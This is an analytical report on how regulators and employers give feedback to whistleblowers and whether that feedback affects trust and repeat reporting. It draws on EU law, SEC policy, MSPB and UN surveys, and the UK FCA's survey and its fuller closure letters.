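# Feedback to whistleblowers and its effect on trust and future reporting

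## What counts as feedback to a whistleblower, and who has to give it?

A whistleblower is a person who learns through work of suspected wrongdoing or danger and reports it to someone able to act on it. Feedback is what the recipient then tells the whistleblower about the steps it took and why. European Union law requires employers and public authorities to give feedback within months, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, generally does not tell a whistleblower whether it has opened an investigation. Whistleblowers who hear nothing may keep quiet the next time, or may take the information to a journalist. This matters wherever insiders see a danger before the authorities do, including in artificial intelligence laboratories.

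A whistleblower can report through an internal channel within the employer, such as a manager, hotline or board committee, or to a recipient agency, a public body that the law names or allows to receive reports. Both are official channels. Going public means giving the information to journalists or publishing it. Fear of retaliation keeps some people from using any of these routes, and laws against dismissal are meant to reduce that fear. Belief in futility, the expectation that reporting will change nothing, is a separate obstacle that a promise of job protection does little to remove.

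### One report from receipt to closure

An invented case illustrates the different messages. An engineer at a train brake manufacturer finds that a part failed a safety test but colleagues recorded passing values. On 2 March she writes to the transport safety regulator.

On 5 March the regulator tells the engineer that her report has arrived and gives her a reference number. This is an acknowledgement, which doesn't assess what she wrote. On 10 April an official asks her for the batch numbers of the brakes. A request for more information isn't feedback either, because she is informing the regulator, although she can infer that somebody has opened the file. In late May the regulator writes that it has decided to inspect the firm's test records, because the batch numbers match brakes now in service, and that she can expect another letter by September. This is a status update, a message about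 what stage an open case has reached. On 20 August she receives a closure letter, in which the regulator reports that inspectors found two false records, the firm must repeat the tests, and the case is closed.

Between these messages, officials read the report, visited the plant and compared the records. That work is follow-up, and they could have done all of it without writing to the engineer.

The main European law on the subject, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), also distinguishes follow-up from feedback. Follow-up is any action the recipient of a report takes to assess whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, to address the breach. It includes internal enquiries, investigations, prosecutions, actions to recover money and closing the procedure. Feedback means telling the reporter what follow-up the recipient has taken or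 plans to take, and on what grounds. A letter that reads only "we have closed your case" lacks the grounds that the definition requires.

An authority can write to the reporter before it has finished its work on the report, or even decided what to do. Under recital 58 of the EU law (European Union, 2019), one of the numbered explanations that precede the law's articles, an employer that is still deciding what to do should tell the reporter so and say what further feedback to expect.

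### Acting and telling

Follow-up and feedback can each occur without the other, so four combinations are possible. In the table, "acted" means the regulator took some step on the substance of the report, such as an inspection or a referral to another body.

| | The regulator told the engineer | The regulator told her nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator acted** | Inspectors visited the plant, ordered new tests, and the regulator wrote to say so. | Inspectors visited the plant and ordered new tests. The engineer has only her reference number. |
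| **The regulator did nothing** | Officials decided that the evidence was too thin to justify an inspection, and wrote to explain. | The report lay in a queue. The engineer has only her reference number. |

If the engineer hears nothing from the regulator, she can't tell from that silence whether it acted. She might see inspectors arrive if she still works at the firm, or read about a fine in the newspapers years later. But inspectors have reason to hide what prompted their visit, and she won't see them if she has left the firm.

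The same gap affects research that relies on reporters' accounts. Vandekerckhove and James (2013), in *Submission to the Call for Evidence on The Whistleblowing Framework*, analysed notes from the telephone advice line of Public Concern at Work, a British organisation that James then directed. In 868 of the cases, the caller had already raised a concern with somebody. Coders classed the result as "nothing is done" in 20 of the 31 cases (65 per cent) where the caller went to a regulator first, and in 32 of the 54 (59 per cent) where the caller went to one at the second attempt. The share was higher for internal recipients, at about 82 per cent for both attempts.

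These numbers describe what callers knew or believed when they rang. The advisers took notes to give advice, and the coders worked from those notes, not from the regulators' files. Some of the 20 regulators may have done nothing, while others may have opened an inquiry without telling the caller or had too little time to begin. Vandekerckhove and James recommended requiring regulators to take some kind of action on every concern, which would address regulators that ignore reports. A regulator that investigates without telling the whistleblower would instead need to write to them. The two also proposed that regulators publish yearly statistics on whistleblowers' concerns and the action taken, which would help show which problem is more common.

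A reply can also leave the whistleblower dissatisfied. Suppose the regulator fully explains to the engineer why the evidence was insufficient, and she thinks the regulator is wrong. She has received feedback but is unhappy with the decision. A survey that asks only whether whistleblowers were content with "the response" will group her with people who never heard back.

### Employer, regulator, public

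Vandekerckhove and James describe British and Australian law as a model with three levels of recipient. The first is the employer, where information given to a manager or a hotline stays inside the organisation and gives it the chance to correct its own wrongdoing. The second is regulators and other bodies that receive reports on behalf of society and step in when the employer cannot or will not deal with the problem. The third is the public, whom the information reaches as directly as possible, usually through the media.

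Each level is a check on the one before. An employer that buries a report risks a visit from the regulator, and a regulator that neglects one risks exposure in the press. The arrangement is meant to make companies answer for how they treat concerns and the people who raise them, not to make them answer to the public for everything they do. Most people begin at the first level. In the advice-line cases, 777 of the 868 callers had first gone to someone inside the organisation, and 31 to a regulator. These callers had all sought advice, so the proportions may not hold for all whistleblowers. An Australian study of public-sector workers, which the submission cites, similarly found that 90 per cent of whistleblowers reported only internally.

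The model has a weakness in the step from the regulator to the public. Vandekerckhove and James describe a regulator as acting for society without giving full details of when and how it does so. The public can hold it to account only if somebody notices that it has failed to act. The person most likely to notice is the one who made the report, but without feedback she cannot tell a failure to act from a discreet investigation. She may go to a newspaper while the regulator is still investigating, perhaps alerting the firm, or keep waiting when the regulator has lost her letter. Feedback would let her go public, the model's third level, only when needed.

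### What the law requires

The EU Directive sets separate rules for employers and for authorities. Member states must write it into national law. It covers listed fields of EU law, including product safety, transport safety, nuclear safety and financial services.

EU law, as consolidated on 30 December 2024, requires private employers with 50 or more workers, and public bodies with some exceptions for small ones, to have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If they send no acknowledgement, the three months run from the end of the seven days. A whistleblower can therefore wait a little over three months for feedback without the employer missing a deadline.

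Authorities also have seven days to acknowledge a report, unless the reporter has asked them not to or they reasonably believe that doing so would risk exposing the reporter's identity. They must give feedback within three months, or six "in duly justified cases", though the article does not specify when the period starts. According to recital 67, the longer period is for cases that may need a lengthy investigation because of their nature and complexity.

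Feedback at three months will often come before there is a result, so the Directive also requires the authority to communicate the final outcome of any investigation that the report triggered, following procedures in national law. EU law sets no deadline for communicating the outcome. In the engineer's case, the late May letter would meet the feedback duty, and the August closure letter would meet the duty to report the outcome.

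National law may let an authority close a case because the breach is clearly minor, or because the report repeats an earlier one and adds nothing meaningful. Either way, the authority must tell the reporter and give its reasons. If it passes a report to another body, it must tell the reporter without delay. Authorities must also publish on their websites how long feedback takes and what type and content to expect, so people know before reporting how much they are likely to hear.

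The duty to give feedback is limited, and the Directive does little to enforce it. Under Recital 66, authorities should tell reporters if they refer a report, close it for lack of evidence or launch an investigation, and explain the grounds. The recital includes the findings and any measures taken only with the qualifier "possibly". The Directive requires states to penalise those who obstruct reports, retaliate, bring vexatious proceedings or reveal a reporter's identity, but it does not require them to penalise a failure to give feedback. However, if a recipient takes no appropriate action within the feedback period, the reporter may gain legal protection for going public.

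The European Union justifies the duty in recital 57 on the grounds that informing the reporter about follow-up is "crucial for building trust in the effectiveness of the overall system" and makes further unnecessary reports or public disclosures less likely. This recital concerns employers, since it opens with "In the context of internal reporting". The reasoning for authorities is split between recital 63, which names lack of confidence in the effectiveness of reporting as one of the main factors that discourage whistleblowers, and recital 67, which mentions the need to avoid unnecessary public disclosures. None of these recitals cites a study, so they are evidence only of what the legislators expected feedback to do.

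All 27 member states have now passed laws to carry out the Directive, but Whistleblowing Monitor considers none of them fully compliant (*Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937*, 2026). In its submission to the European Commission's ongoing evaluation of the Directive, NEIWA (2026), the network of authorities that handle whistleblowers' reports, complained that there is no clear guidance on what it means to follow up on a report. It added that in many cases employees do not trust the reporting channels that exist, and listed the "perceived ineffectiveness of follow-up procedures" among the common difficulties.

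The SEC, by contrast, does not normally tell whistleblowers what it does with their reports. Suppose the brake firm sells shares in the United States and hid the failed tests from its investors, which gives the engineer something to report to the SEC. She gets an immediate acknowledgement and a confirmation number if she uses the online portal, but no acknowledgement letter if she posts a paper form, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Staff then examine the tip and may assign it to an investigative team or forward it to colleagues who are already looking into the firm, but she will not normally learn which. The SEC generally does not comment on whether it has opened an investigation or how one is going. Its staff defend this policy as necessary to protect investigations but concede that it "can be frustrating". The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality*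 (2017, last reviewed or updated in June 2025) is worded more strictly. It states that, subject to freedom of information law, the SEC "cannot disclose the existence or non-existence of an investigation" until the matter enters the public record of a proceeding.

The engineer's first definite news may therefore be a notice on a website. The SEC pays eligible whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects, and it posts a notice of each case in which sanctions exceed $1 million. She then has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff who have worked with her may alert her as a courtesy, but she is responsible for checking the notices. The SEC gives no status updates while her application is pending, but it will notify her of its preliminary decision.

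Debra Katz and Michael Filoromo III, two lawyers who represent whistleblowers, wrote in Bloomberg Law's *Being a Whistleblower Is Hard Enough. SEC Policies Make It Harder* (2024) that the reference number is increasingly the last thing many of their clients hear. They argued that without updates, nobody can make an informed choice between waiting and moving on. They drew on their own practice and talks with fellow lawyers, not a count of cases, and they have a stake because a lawyer who misses the 90-day window may face a malpractice claim. The SEC's own guidance contradicts their statement that the agency confirms tips sent by post, but it supports their main point that whistleblowers normally hear nothing after the receipt.

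### What "trust" can mean

The claim in recital 57 can be tested only if trust is defined as something a researcher can count. At least four measures are possible, and one can change without the others.

Stated satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect: an agency asks people how satisfied they were after their cases close. Their answers reflect the outcome of the case as well as the quality of the reply, and they come only from people who choose to respond. Willingness to report again is closer to what an agency needs to know, and researchers can ask about it in surveys or experiments. But the answers are still only statements of intent, made when the respondent risks nothing.

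Actual repeat reports carry more weight because they are behaviour, but they need careful interpretation. An engineer who reports a second falsified test two years later shows some confidence in the regulator, while one who sends the same report three times because nobody answered shows the reverse. Her repeats are the "further unnecessary reports" that feedback ought to reduce. A simple total would count both as trust, so a sound measure has to separate new matters from old ones. It also has to allow for the fact that many people come across serious wrongdoing only once in a career. The official European figures will not provide such a measure. Under the Directive, member states are to submit yearly numbers of reports, investigations and outcomes, where these are available centrally, and estimates of the money lost and recovered, but not the number of reporters who received feedback or reported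 again. NEIWA describes the data that many states send as partial or incomplete.

People's willingness to give their names shows whether they trust the recipient to keep their identity confidential. A person may be sure that a regulator will act but still fear that it will accidentally reveal her name, so a rise in named reports could be due entirely to better confidentiality rather than better feedback. Comparing countries is harder still because, according to NEIWA, national rules on anonymous reports range from total prohibition to full acceptance.

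## Do people who hear nothing stop reporting?

Many employees who see wrongdoing and keep quiet believe that a report would change nothing. In large surveys of US federal workers and United Nations staff, more of them gave this reason than cited fear of retaliation. The surveys recorded what people expected, and many of those who expected no change had not reported the matter to anyone, so the results do not show that unanswered reports led to this belief.

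### Why witnesses kept quiet

The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which rules on federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service, first surveyed federal workers about whistleblowing in 1980. For its 1992 survey, it sent questionnaires to a random sample of 20,851 people, and 13,432 (64 per cent) replied, according to its report *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993). About 18 per cent of respondents said that in the previous 12 months they had seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency. Half of these witnesses had reported it to someone other than a relative, friend or colleague.

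MSPB asked the witnesses who had not reported why, and let them choose several reasons from a list. The most common, chosen by 59 per cent, was "I did not think anything would be done to correct activity". Thirty-three per cent were afraid of retaliation at work, 28 per cent thought reporting was too great a risk, and 20 per cent feared that their identity would become known. Only 10 per cent thought that nothing could be done. MSPB took the difference between the 59 and 10 per cent as a sign that these witnesses doubted the recipients' willingness to act. A recipient that has acted on earlier reports could reduce that doubt by telling people so.

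A decade earlier, in MSPB's 1983 survey, 69 per cent of employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The main reason, which 53 per cent gave, was the belief that nothing would be done to correct the problem.

United Nations staff gave similar answers in late 2017. Cronin and Afifi (2018), in *Review of Whistle-Blower Policies and Practices in United Nations System Organizations*, surveyed personnel across the UN system for the Joint Inspection Unit, its external oversight body. About 45 per cent of respondents said they had witnessed misconduct or wrongdoing in the past five years, and 47 per cent of those said they had reported it. The others could give several reasons for not doing so:

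- 66 per cent had no trust that the organisation would take any meaningful action.
- 56 per cent lacked confidence that it would keep their report confidential and protect them.
- 50 per cent said the person involved was senior to them or influential.
- 49 per cent doubted that the system was efficient or effective.
- 41 per cent feared for their job or career.
- 39 per cent feared retaliation.

The UN sample is large but weaker than MSPB's. The organisations emailed the questionnaire to about 153,000 people, and 15,865 completed it, roughly one in ten. Response rates ran from 2.4 per cent at the UN Development Programme to 43.8 per cent at the World Meteorological Organization. Cronin and Afifi give a margin of error of 0.74 per cent for the system as a whole, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and these respondents chose whether to take part. Staff with a grievance may have been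 more likely to answer and frightened staff less likely, and a bigger sample would not correct for either. The 66 per cent figure therefore applies only to the silent witnesses who replied, and the share among all UN staff who kept quiet could be quite different.

### What people say they would do

In 2010 MSPB invited 71,970 federal employees to take part in a survey, and about 42,000 (58 per cent) did. It published the results in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). MSPB asked all respondents, whether or not they had seen any wrongdoing, to imagine that the next day they would observe a health or safety danger, unlawful behaviour, fraud, waste or abuse. They then rated how far each of 21 considerations would affect their decision on whether to report it.

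Fifty-four per cent said the belief that "nothing would be done to stop it" would matter to some or a great extent, making it the fourth most common concern. The top concern was having sufficient proof, at 74 per cent, followed by two worries about whether the event was serious enough to count, each at 58 per cent. MSPB pointed out that these concerns overlap, because managers are more likely to act on a serious allegation with good evidence. Someone who doubts their proof therefore has more reason to expect that nothing will happen.

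Most respondents were describing a situation they had not recently faced, since only 11 per cent had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. People can also overestimate how likely they are to report. In the 1992 survey, the share of all respondents who said they would be somewhat or very likely to blow the whistle ranged from 69 per cent if the wrongdoer was their immediate supervisor to 92 per cent if it was a contractor or vendor. Among those who had actually seen wrongdoing, 50 per cent had reported it to someone who might act. The comparison isn't exact, because the witnesses were a minority of the sample and their cases were a different mix, but the gap is wide enough to make stated intentions a poor guide to numbers of reports.

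Witnesses were also much more likely to report some types of wrongdoing than others. In 1992, 78 per cent of those who saw a danger to public health or safety reported it, against 37 per cent of those who saw theft of federal property and 35 per cent of those who saw someone use an official position for personal benefit. Some people may report a danger to life even when they have little hope of a response, or they may expect a better response to a danger than to a petty theft. MSPB suggested both seriousness and faith in corrective action as explanations.

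### Futility against fear

In each of the surveys with comparable figures, belief in futility comes out ahead of any single item about retaliation.

| Survey | Who gave reasons | Nothing would be done | Closest items on fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSPB, 1992 | Witnesses who had not reported | 59% | 33% retaliation at work; 28% too great a risk |
| MSPB, 2010 | All respondents, about an imagined case | 54% | 39% other retaliation; 37% suspension, demotion or dismissal |
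| Cronin and Afifi, 2017 | Witnesses who had not reported | 66% | 41% loss of job or harm to career; 39% retaliation |

The questionnaires exaggerate futility's lead over fear because they list several items for fear but only one or two for futility. In 1992 a frightened witness could choose retaliation, risk or exposure of identity. The share who were afraid could be anywhere from about 33 per cent, if the same people chose all three, to 81 per cent, if no one chose more than one. The published percentages don't show how many people chose more than one, so they can't establish that fewer people were afraid than thought reporting pointless. The UN figures have the same problem. Fear for a job or career and fear of retaliation are separate items, and 56 per cent chose another item that combines confidentiality with protection.

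MSPB nevertheless concluded from its 2010 survey that whether an agency would act on a report mattered more to employees than fear of any unpleasant consequence. It relied partly on a question about what would encourage people to report. Ninety per cent said it was somewhat or very important that something would be done to correct the activity, and only 62 per cent said the same about protection from reprisal. The 62 per cent figure looks like a misprint. In the report's appendix, the answers about reprisal add up to only 77 per cent, while those about corrective action add up to 100. The reprisal entry for "somewhat important" is 2.5 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent in 1992. If the missing answers belong there, about 85 per cent considered protection from reprisal important. Slightly more people called protection "very important" (59 per cent) than corrective action (57 per cent). This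 question therefore gives little support to MSPB's conclusion, which has to rest on the list of 21 considerations.

The ranking of reasons also changes with what is being reported. Cronin and Afifi separately asked UN staff who said they had suffered retaliation why they had not reported it. Of these, 58 per cent lacked confidence that the organisation would protect them against the retaliator, and the same share feared that reporting would make things worse. Doubt that meaningful action would follow was not among the five leading reasons, though 50 per cent doubted that the organisation would review their allegations impartially. People who have already suffered retaliation for speaking up seem to think first about whether reporting again would bring them more harm.

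Surveys of company employees do not settle the order either. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), which draws on a survey of workplaces in 42 countries, describes employees in weak "speak-up cultures" as doubting that their reports are confidential and keeping quiet for fear of retaliation. The survey had more than 75,000 respondents, of whom 8 per cent worked in a strong speak-up culture, according to VCU's *Compliance Corner*, a university newsletter. The compliance writer Jaclyn Jaeger's list of some of the top reasons for silence in the initiative's research includes disbelief in corrective action, distrust of confidentiality, fear of losing a job and fear of getting somebody else into trouble. Ethisphere, which sells compliance services, also names both retaliation and doubt about meaningful change. It adds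 that employees generally trust their organisation to take concerns seriously and investigate them, yet many who observe misconduct still don't report it.

Fear and a sense of futility can also combine to deter reporting. The engineer at the brake manufacturer might accept some risk of dismissal if she expected the regulator to get dangerous brakes off the trains, but she would be less willing to if she expected her report to sit in a queue. Cronin and Afifi similarly argue that people first judge whether the system is trustworthy, and that a weak system increases their personal fears. If so, a reporter who hears nothing could become more afraid as well as more doubtful, and an agency that shows it acts on reports could make the remaining risk seem worth taking.

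Differences in who reports could reflect either fear of retaliation or doubt that reporting will get a result. In the UN survey, 62 per cent of senior managers who had witnessed misconduct said they had reported it, compared with 37 per cent of consultants, interns and others without staff status. Witnesses on permanent contracts also reported more often than those on temporary ones (51 per cent compared with 39). Cronin and Afifi note that senior managers are probably the best protected from retaliation. Their reports probably also get the most attention, so their higher rate of reporting may reflect confidence in getting a result.

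The share of federal employees who perceived retaliation against whistleblowers rose from 8.1 per cent in 2010 to 14.3 per cent in 2016, then fell to 6.5 per cent in 2021, according to Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023). The 2021 figure needs some caution, because MSPB announced a revision of the dataset in *Notice Regarding* (2025) and said it would not update reports that used the original version. The 2021 survey provides no matching trend for futility. The proposed questions in MSPB's *2021 Merit Principles Survey* include one on why victims of sexual harassment did not file a formal complaint, with "I did not think the outcome would be worth the effort" as a possible answer, but none on why witnesses of other wrongdoing kept quiet. If retaliation did become less common after 2016, the survey cannot show whether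 employees also became more hopeful about results.

### Where the belief comes from

A person who reports and hears nothing may conclude that the recipient did nothing, and keep quiet the next time. The surveys mostly cover the decision to keep quiet, not what led to it. In 1992, MSPB gave witnesses who hadn't reported a list of specific reasons to choose from, and an unanswered earlier report was not on it. Nor is it among the six leading reasons in the UN survey.

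Comments that MSPB printed from its 1992 respondents show other ways people can come to expect nothing. One employee reported waste but found no manager willing to stop it. Managers typically answered that they would correct it next time, but two such occasions had already passed. A faster or more courteous reply would not have stopped the waste. Another employee saw wasteful and improper activities but never told the supervisors, who seemed to know about them already and to be ignoring them. This employee could not have received feedback, because there was no report to answer.

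An employee's general opinion of the workplace may also affect the answers. In 2010 MSPB measured how "engaged" employees were, meaning how strongly they felt connected to their work, colleagues and organisation. About 65 per cent of those who felt they could disclose wrongdoing without making their lives harder counted as engaged, against 18.5 per cent of those who disagreed. The disclosure question was about safety rather than results, but discontented employees may well answer negatively about both. A survey taken at one moment can't separate a bad experience of reporting from a generally low opinion of the employer.

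In most cases, the response that respondents doubted was probably a manager's. In 1992, 36 per cent of witnesses to wrongdoing had told their immediate supervisor and 20 per cent a higher one. About 6 per cent had gone to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, and fewer than 1 per cent to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal body that receives whistleblowers' disclosures. The pattern was similar in 2010. Among UN staff who had reported, 59 per cent told their immediate supervisor and 28 per cent the internal oversight office. Employees can often see whether a supervisor has dealt with a problem in their workplace, so feedback probably matters more when the report goes to a regulator, though these surveys did not test that.

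### People who had already reported

People who have made a report are better placed to describe the effect of a reply. Cronin and Afifi asked such people how satisfied they were with the procedures for handling their reports. For every internal channel, fewer than half were fully or partly satisfied, ranging from 33 per cent for middle management to 47 per cent for internal oversight. These ratings don't show whether people were dissatisfied because they heard nothing, because nothing was done, or because they disliked the decision.

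Interviews offer more direct evidence. In a study for the Joint Inspection Unit, Cronin and Afifi looked at 17 people who had reported both misconduct and retaliation. Many felt vulnerable and anxious because of the lack of follow-up and communication during the investigation. Most said they would weigh the personal risks before reporting again or advising others to. Even so, Cronin and Afifi write that in most cases the complainants would definitely report misconduct again. With hindsight, they would have avoided the usual channels, perhaps by going straight to the person with authority to act or to somebody outside the organisation.

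For these 17 people, the experience seems to have damaged their trust in particular channels more than their willingness to speak up. They are not typical reporters, because the inspectors chose cases that included retaliation and several of the people had lost or left their jobs. What they said about reporting again is only a statement of intent. They also suffered much worse treatment than poor communication, so it is impossible to say how they would have felt if the organisation had protected them but failed to write.

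### What changes when more people report

Comparing 1983 with 1992 gives another reason not to treat the futility figures as a measure of how much hearing nothing back deters people from reporting. The share of witnesses who reported rose from 30 to 50 per cent, even though the share of non-reporters who blamed futility also rose, from 53 to 59 per cent. The share of reporters who said they had experienced or been threatened with reprisal rose too, from 24 to 37 per cent. If the reasons people give for not reporting directly determined how many people report, reporting should have fallen.

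One likely explanation is that the group of silent witnesses had changed. When more people come forward, those who remain quiet may be the most sceptical, so the percentage who cite futility can rise even as futility keeps fewer people silent overall. The share of all witnesses who kept quiet and cited futility appears to have fallen, from about 37 per cent in 1983 (53 per cent of the 69 per cent who did not report) to at most 30 per cent in 1992 (59 per cent of the half who told nobody able to act). The size of the fall is uncertain because the questions may not have been identical in both years. An agency that improved its replies and then surveyed only the people still silent could therefore wrongly conclude that it had failed.

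MSPB thought that stronger legal protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 and programmes encouraging employees to raise problems might have contributed to the increase in reporting. It had no comparison group to test either idea, and nothing in the survey suggests that feedback had improved.

### How many silent witnesses a reply could reach

The surveys give a rough upper limit on what better feedback could achieve. Of every 100 UN respondents who had witnessed misconduct, about 35 did not report it and said one reason was that they did not trust the organisation to act (66 per cent of the 53 per cent who did not report). Feedback would not have led all of them to report. Respondents could choose several reasons, so some of the 35 may also have feared for their jobs. If the organisation really was failing to act, it would have had no action to tell them about. Those who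 had never reported anything could learn only from how the organisation treated other people.

MSPB recommended feedback partly because it thought colleagues who see managers dismiss one person's concern might not bother to raise their own. It advised managers who find no wrongdoing to tell the employee that they took the allegation seriously, why they rejected it, and that she was right to come forward. It advised managers who confirm the allegation to tell her what they did about it, as far as the law permits. Cronin and Afifi wanted UN organisations to go further and publish allegations, findings and outcomes every year, with due regard for confidentiality, which would inform staff who don't know anyone who has reported.

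Both recommendations are plausible, but the surveys include no before-and-after comparison. A direct test would start with people who have already made a report and record separately what the recipient did and what it told them. It would then follow them until they came across a new problem, to see whether they reported it. A survey of an agency's own whistleblowers, such as the one by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, can cover the early part of that test, and studies that count repeat reports can cover the end. Judging by the employee surveys alone, people often stay silent because they believe reporting is futile, and this is probably a stronger reason than many anti-retaliation laws allow for. The surveys don't measure how much a lack of feedback contributes to that belief.

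## What happened when Britain's financial regulator began to explain its decisions?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, advisers and other financial firms in Britain, surveyed some of its whistleblowers in January 2022. Most of those who replied were dissatisfied, and many complained that they couldn't tell what the FCA had done with their reports. The FCA has since begun sending more detailed letters when it closes a case, and in 2025/26 it received 22 per cent more reports than the year before. It presents the increase as a sign of trust, but its published figures don't show whether people who received a letter valued it or reported again.

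### The survey of January 2022

The FCA invited 68 people who had reported to it in 2021–22 to complete an online questionnaire. Twenty-one did, and three more answered some of the questions, according to the FCA's *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023). The FCA had picked people who should have received regular updates, so the answers are little evidence about those who heard nothing. With only 21 complete responses, a view held by half of all whistleblowers could easily have appeared in anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent of them. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply.

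Thirteen of the 21 whistleblowers said they had turned to the FCA because an internal complaint was ignored. Seventeen had accepted the FCA's offer to keep them informed while it reviewed their reports, but most of them were not reassured by the updates, which they said "lacked substance" and "didn't say if the FCA was investigating or not". Twelve were still waiting for a final reply. Of the nine who had received one, eight were dissatisfied with the outcome. Overall, 15 of the 21 were "extremely" or "somewhat" dissatisfied with how the FCA had handled their report, according to the journalist Sahar Nazir in *FCA strengthens whistleblower practices after backlash*.

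Complaints about the final replies ranged from "no explanation, no opportunity to discuss" to "no real consequences" for wrongdoers. A fuller letter could answer the first complaint but not the second, which is about what the FCA did to the firm.

Respondents had fewer doubts about confidentiality. All but one of the 21 said the whistleblowing team had explained at least moderately well how it would protect their identity. But nine of the 19 who answered a question about how their report would progress said the team had not explained this well.

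About half of the respondents said they would report to the FCA again. Those who ruled it out gave reasons such as "no idea what has been done", "no report of the outcome" and "no actions were undertaken by the FCA". The first two reasons concern a lack of feedback, while the third is a claim that the FCA did not act. The FCA said that about a third of the cases it had received and closed since January 2022 had led to action, such as a letter to the firm, a visit or enforcement. Some respondents who thought it had done nothing may therefore have been wrong and others right, but the FCA did not publish a comparison of their answers with its files.

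Delays made it harder for whistleblowers to tell whether the FCA had acted. When the FCA requires a firm to make changes, it keeps the case open until the firm has finished, which can take a long time if the changes involve new computer systems. The FCA accepted that there was "a direct connection" between its limited feedback and the belief that it had not acted.

### What section 348 forbids

The FCA attributed much of the lack of detail in its replies to section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. This section imposes a form of statutory secrecy, a legal ban on disclosing information that an agency obtains in its work. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who independently reviews complaints about Britain's financial regulators, has pointed out that breaking the ban is a criminal offence.

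*Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 348* (2000) bars the FCA from disclosing information that it received for its statutory work and that relates to anyone's business or other affairs. The FCA needs consent from whoever supplied the information and, if different, from the person it concerns. Suppose a trader reports that her firm is hiding losses, and the FCA obtains the firm's trading records. The FCA would normally need the firm's consent to tell her what the records contain, and asking could alert the firm to her report.

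The ban does not cover a summary from which nobody can work out information about a particular person or firm. This exception helps with annual statistics but not much with a letter to the trader, who knows which firm she reported. Section 348 also does not cover information that the FCA created itself, which is more useful to her. According to the FCA's *Information we can share*, this includes its opinion on whether a firm is complying with the rules and its decisions about what to do in an inquiry. The FCA could therefore tell the trader that it had decided to examine the firm's records and found no breach, provided it did not reveal what the records contained.

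Under a separate policy, the FCA does not normally disclose that action is continuing unless the firm agrees. This may be why the updates in the survey didn't mention whether the FCA was investigating. The FCA could change this policy without going to Parliament.

Another exception allows the FCA to disclose even confidential information. Section 349 of the same Act (*Part XXIII Public Record, Disclosure of Information and Co-operation*) lifts the ban for disclosures that help to carry out a public function, if Treasury regulations permit them. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001* permit the FCA to disclose such information to anyone in order to help the FCA carry out its own public functions.

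The FCA's reasoning in its report on the survey closely follows this regulation, though the report doesn't cite it. The results had led the FCA to reconsider whether it could tell whistleblowers more where this was necessary for them to have confidence in it and "to better enable us to carry out our statutory functions". If distrustful whistleblowers stop supplying information that the FCA needs, explaining its decisions to them becomes part of its job. The survey gave the FCA evidence of this distrust, and it promised that final replies would include the steps it had taken, its reasons for acting or not acting, and the outcome. A legal commentary on JD Supra warned that doing this within section 348 "may be easier said than done", because staff would still risk prosecution if no exception applied.

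### From a pilot to a standard letter

In September 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began a six-month pilot in which supervisors, the staff who oversee firms, were asked to record how they had assessed and resolved certain whistleblowing cases. Staff used this record to fill in a template letter or email, which they sent to the whistleblower when the case closed. The whistleblowing team passes reports to other departments for assessment, so without such a record it may have little to tell the whistleblower.

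The letters also asked recipients what they thought of the feedback. Their answers would be better evidence than the 2022 survey on whether the new approach worked, because these people had just read an explanation of their own case. In *Information on whistle-blowers* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA refused to release the answers, arguing that publishing them at that stage would be likely to prejudice its regulatory work. That argument is easier to accept for comments about identifiable firms than for a count of how many recipients found the letter useful, but the FCA provided no such count.

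The FCA called the fuller letters "Enhanced Final Feedback" in its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25* (2025). They tell whistleblowers what steps the FCA took or did not take, and why, as far as confidentiality law allows. Neither this report nor the next one reproduces a letter, so outsiders can't judge how specific the letters are.

The letters also do little for people whose cases are still open. In the 2022 survey, more respondents were waiting for a final reply than had received one, and the complaints about empty updates concerned that wait. The FCA said it would aim to tell people earlier when it could not take a report further, but it did not promise to tell them when it had opened an investigation.

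### Do more reports mean more trust?

The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) cites the 22 per cent rise in reports as evidence of the public's "continued trust". The table compares the two years since the FCA introduced the fuller letters. "Direct action" includes enforcement and asking a firm for information.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| New reports | 1,131 | 1,375 |
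| Whistleblowers who gave contact details | about 68% | 68% |
| Cases closed | 1,763 | 1,252 |
| Closed cases with direct action | 908 (51%) | 523 (42%) |
| Closed cases with significant action, such as enforcement | 81 (5%) | 59 (5%) |

A backlog probably explains part of the fall in direct action from 51 to 42 per cent. In 2024/25, the year of the higher figure, the FCA made a targeted effort to close older cases and began to count every case it closed, regardless of when the report had arrived. Of the 521 cases that arrived and closed within that year, 149 (29 per cent) led to direct action, compared with 61 per cent of the 1,242 older cases. Cases in which a firm has to change something stay open longer, so closing many old ones raises the share that led to action. For the same reason, the 51 per cent doesn't show that the FCA had become more active since 2022, when it put the share at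 about a third.

The share of whistleblowers who gave contact details is weak evidence of growing trust. The FCA argues that the figure, 68 per cent, shows "strong trust", including in its ability to keep identities confidential. But the share did not change between the two years, and before the pilot the FCA had already reported that only around a third of whistleblowers chose to stay anonymous. If the letters had made people more willing to identify themselves, the share should have risen. The letters also have limited reach, since the FCA can't write to whistleblowers who leave no contact details.

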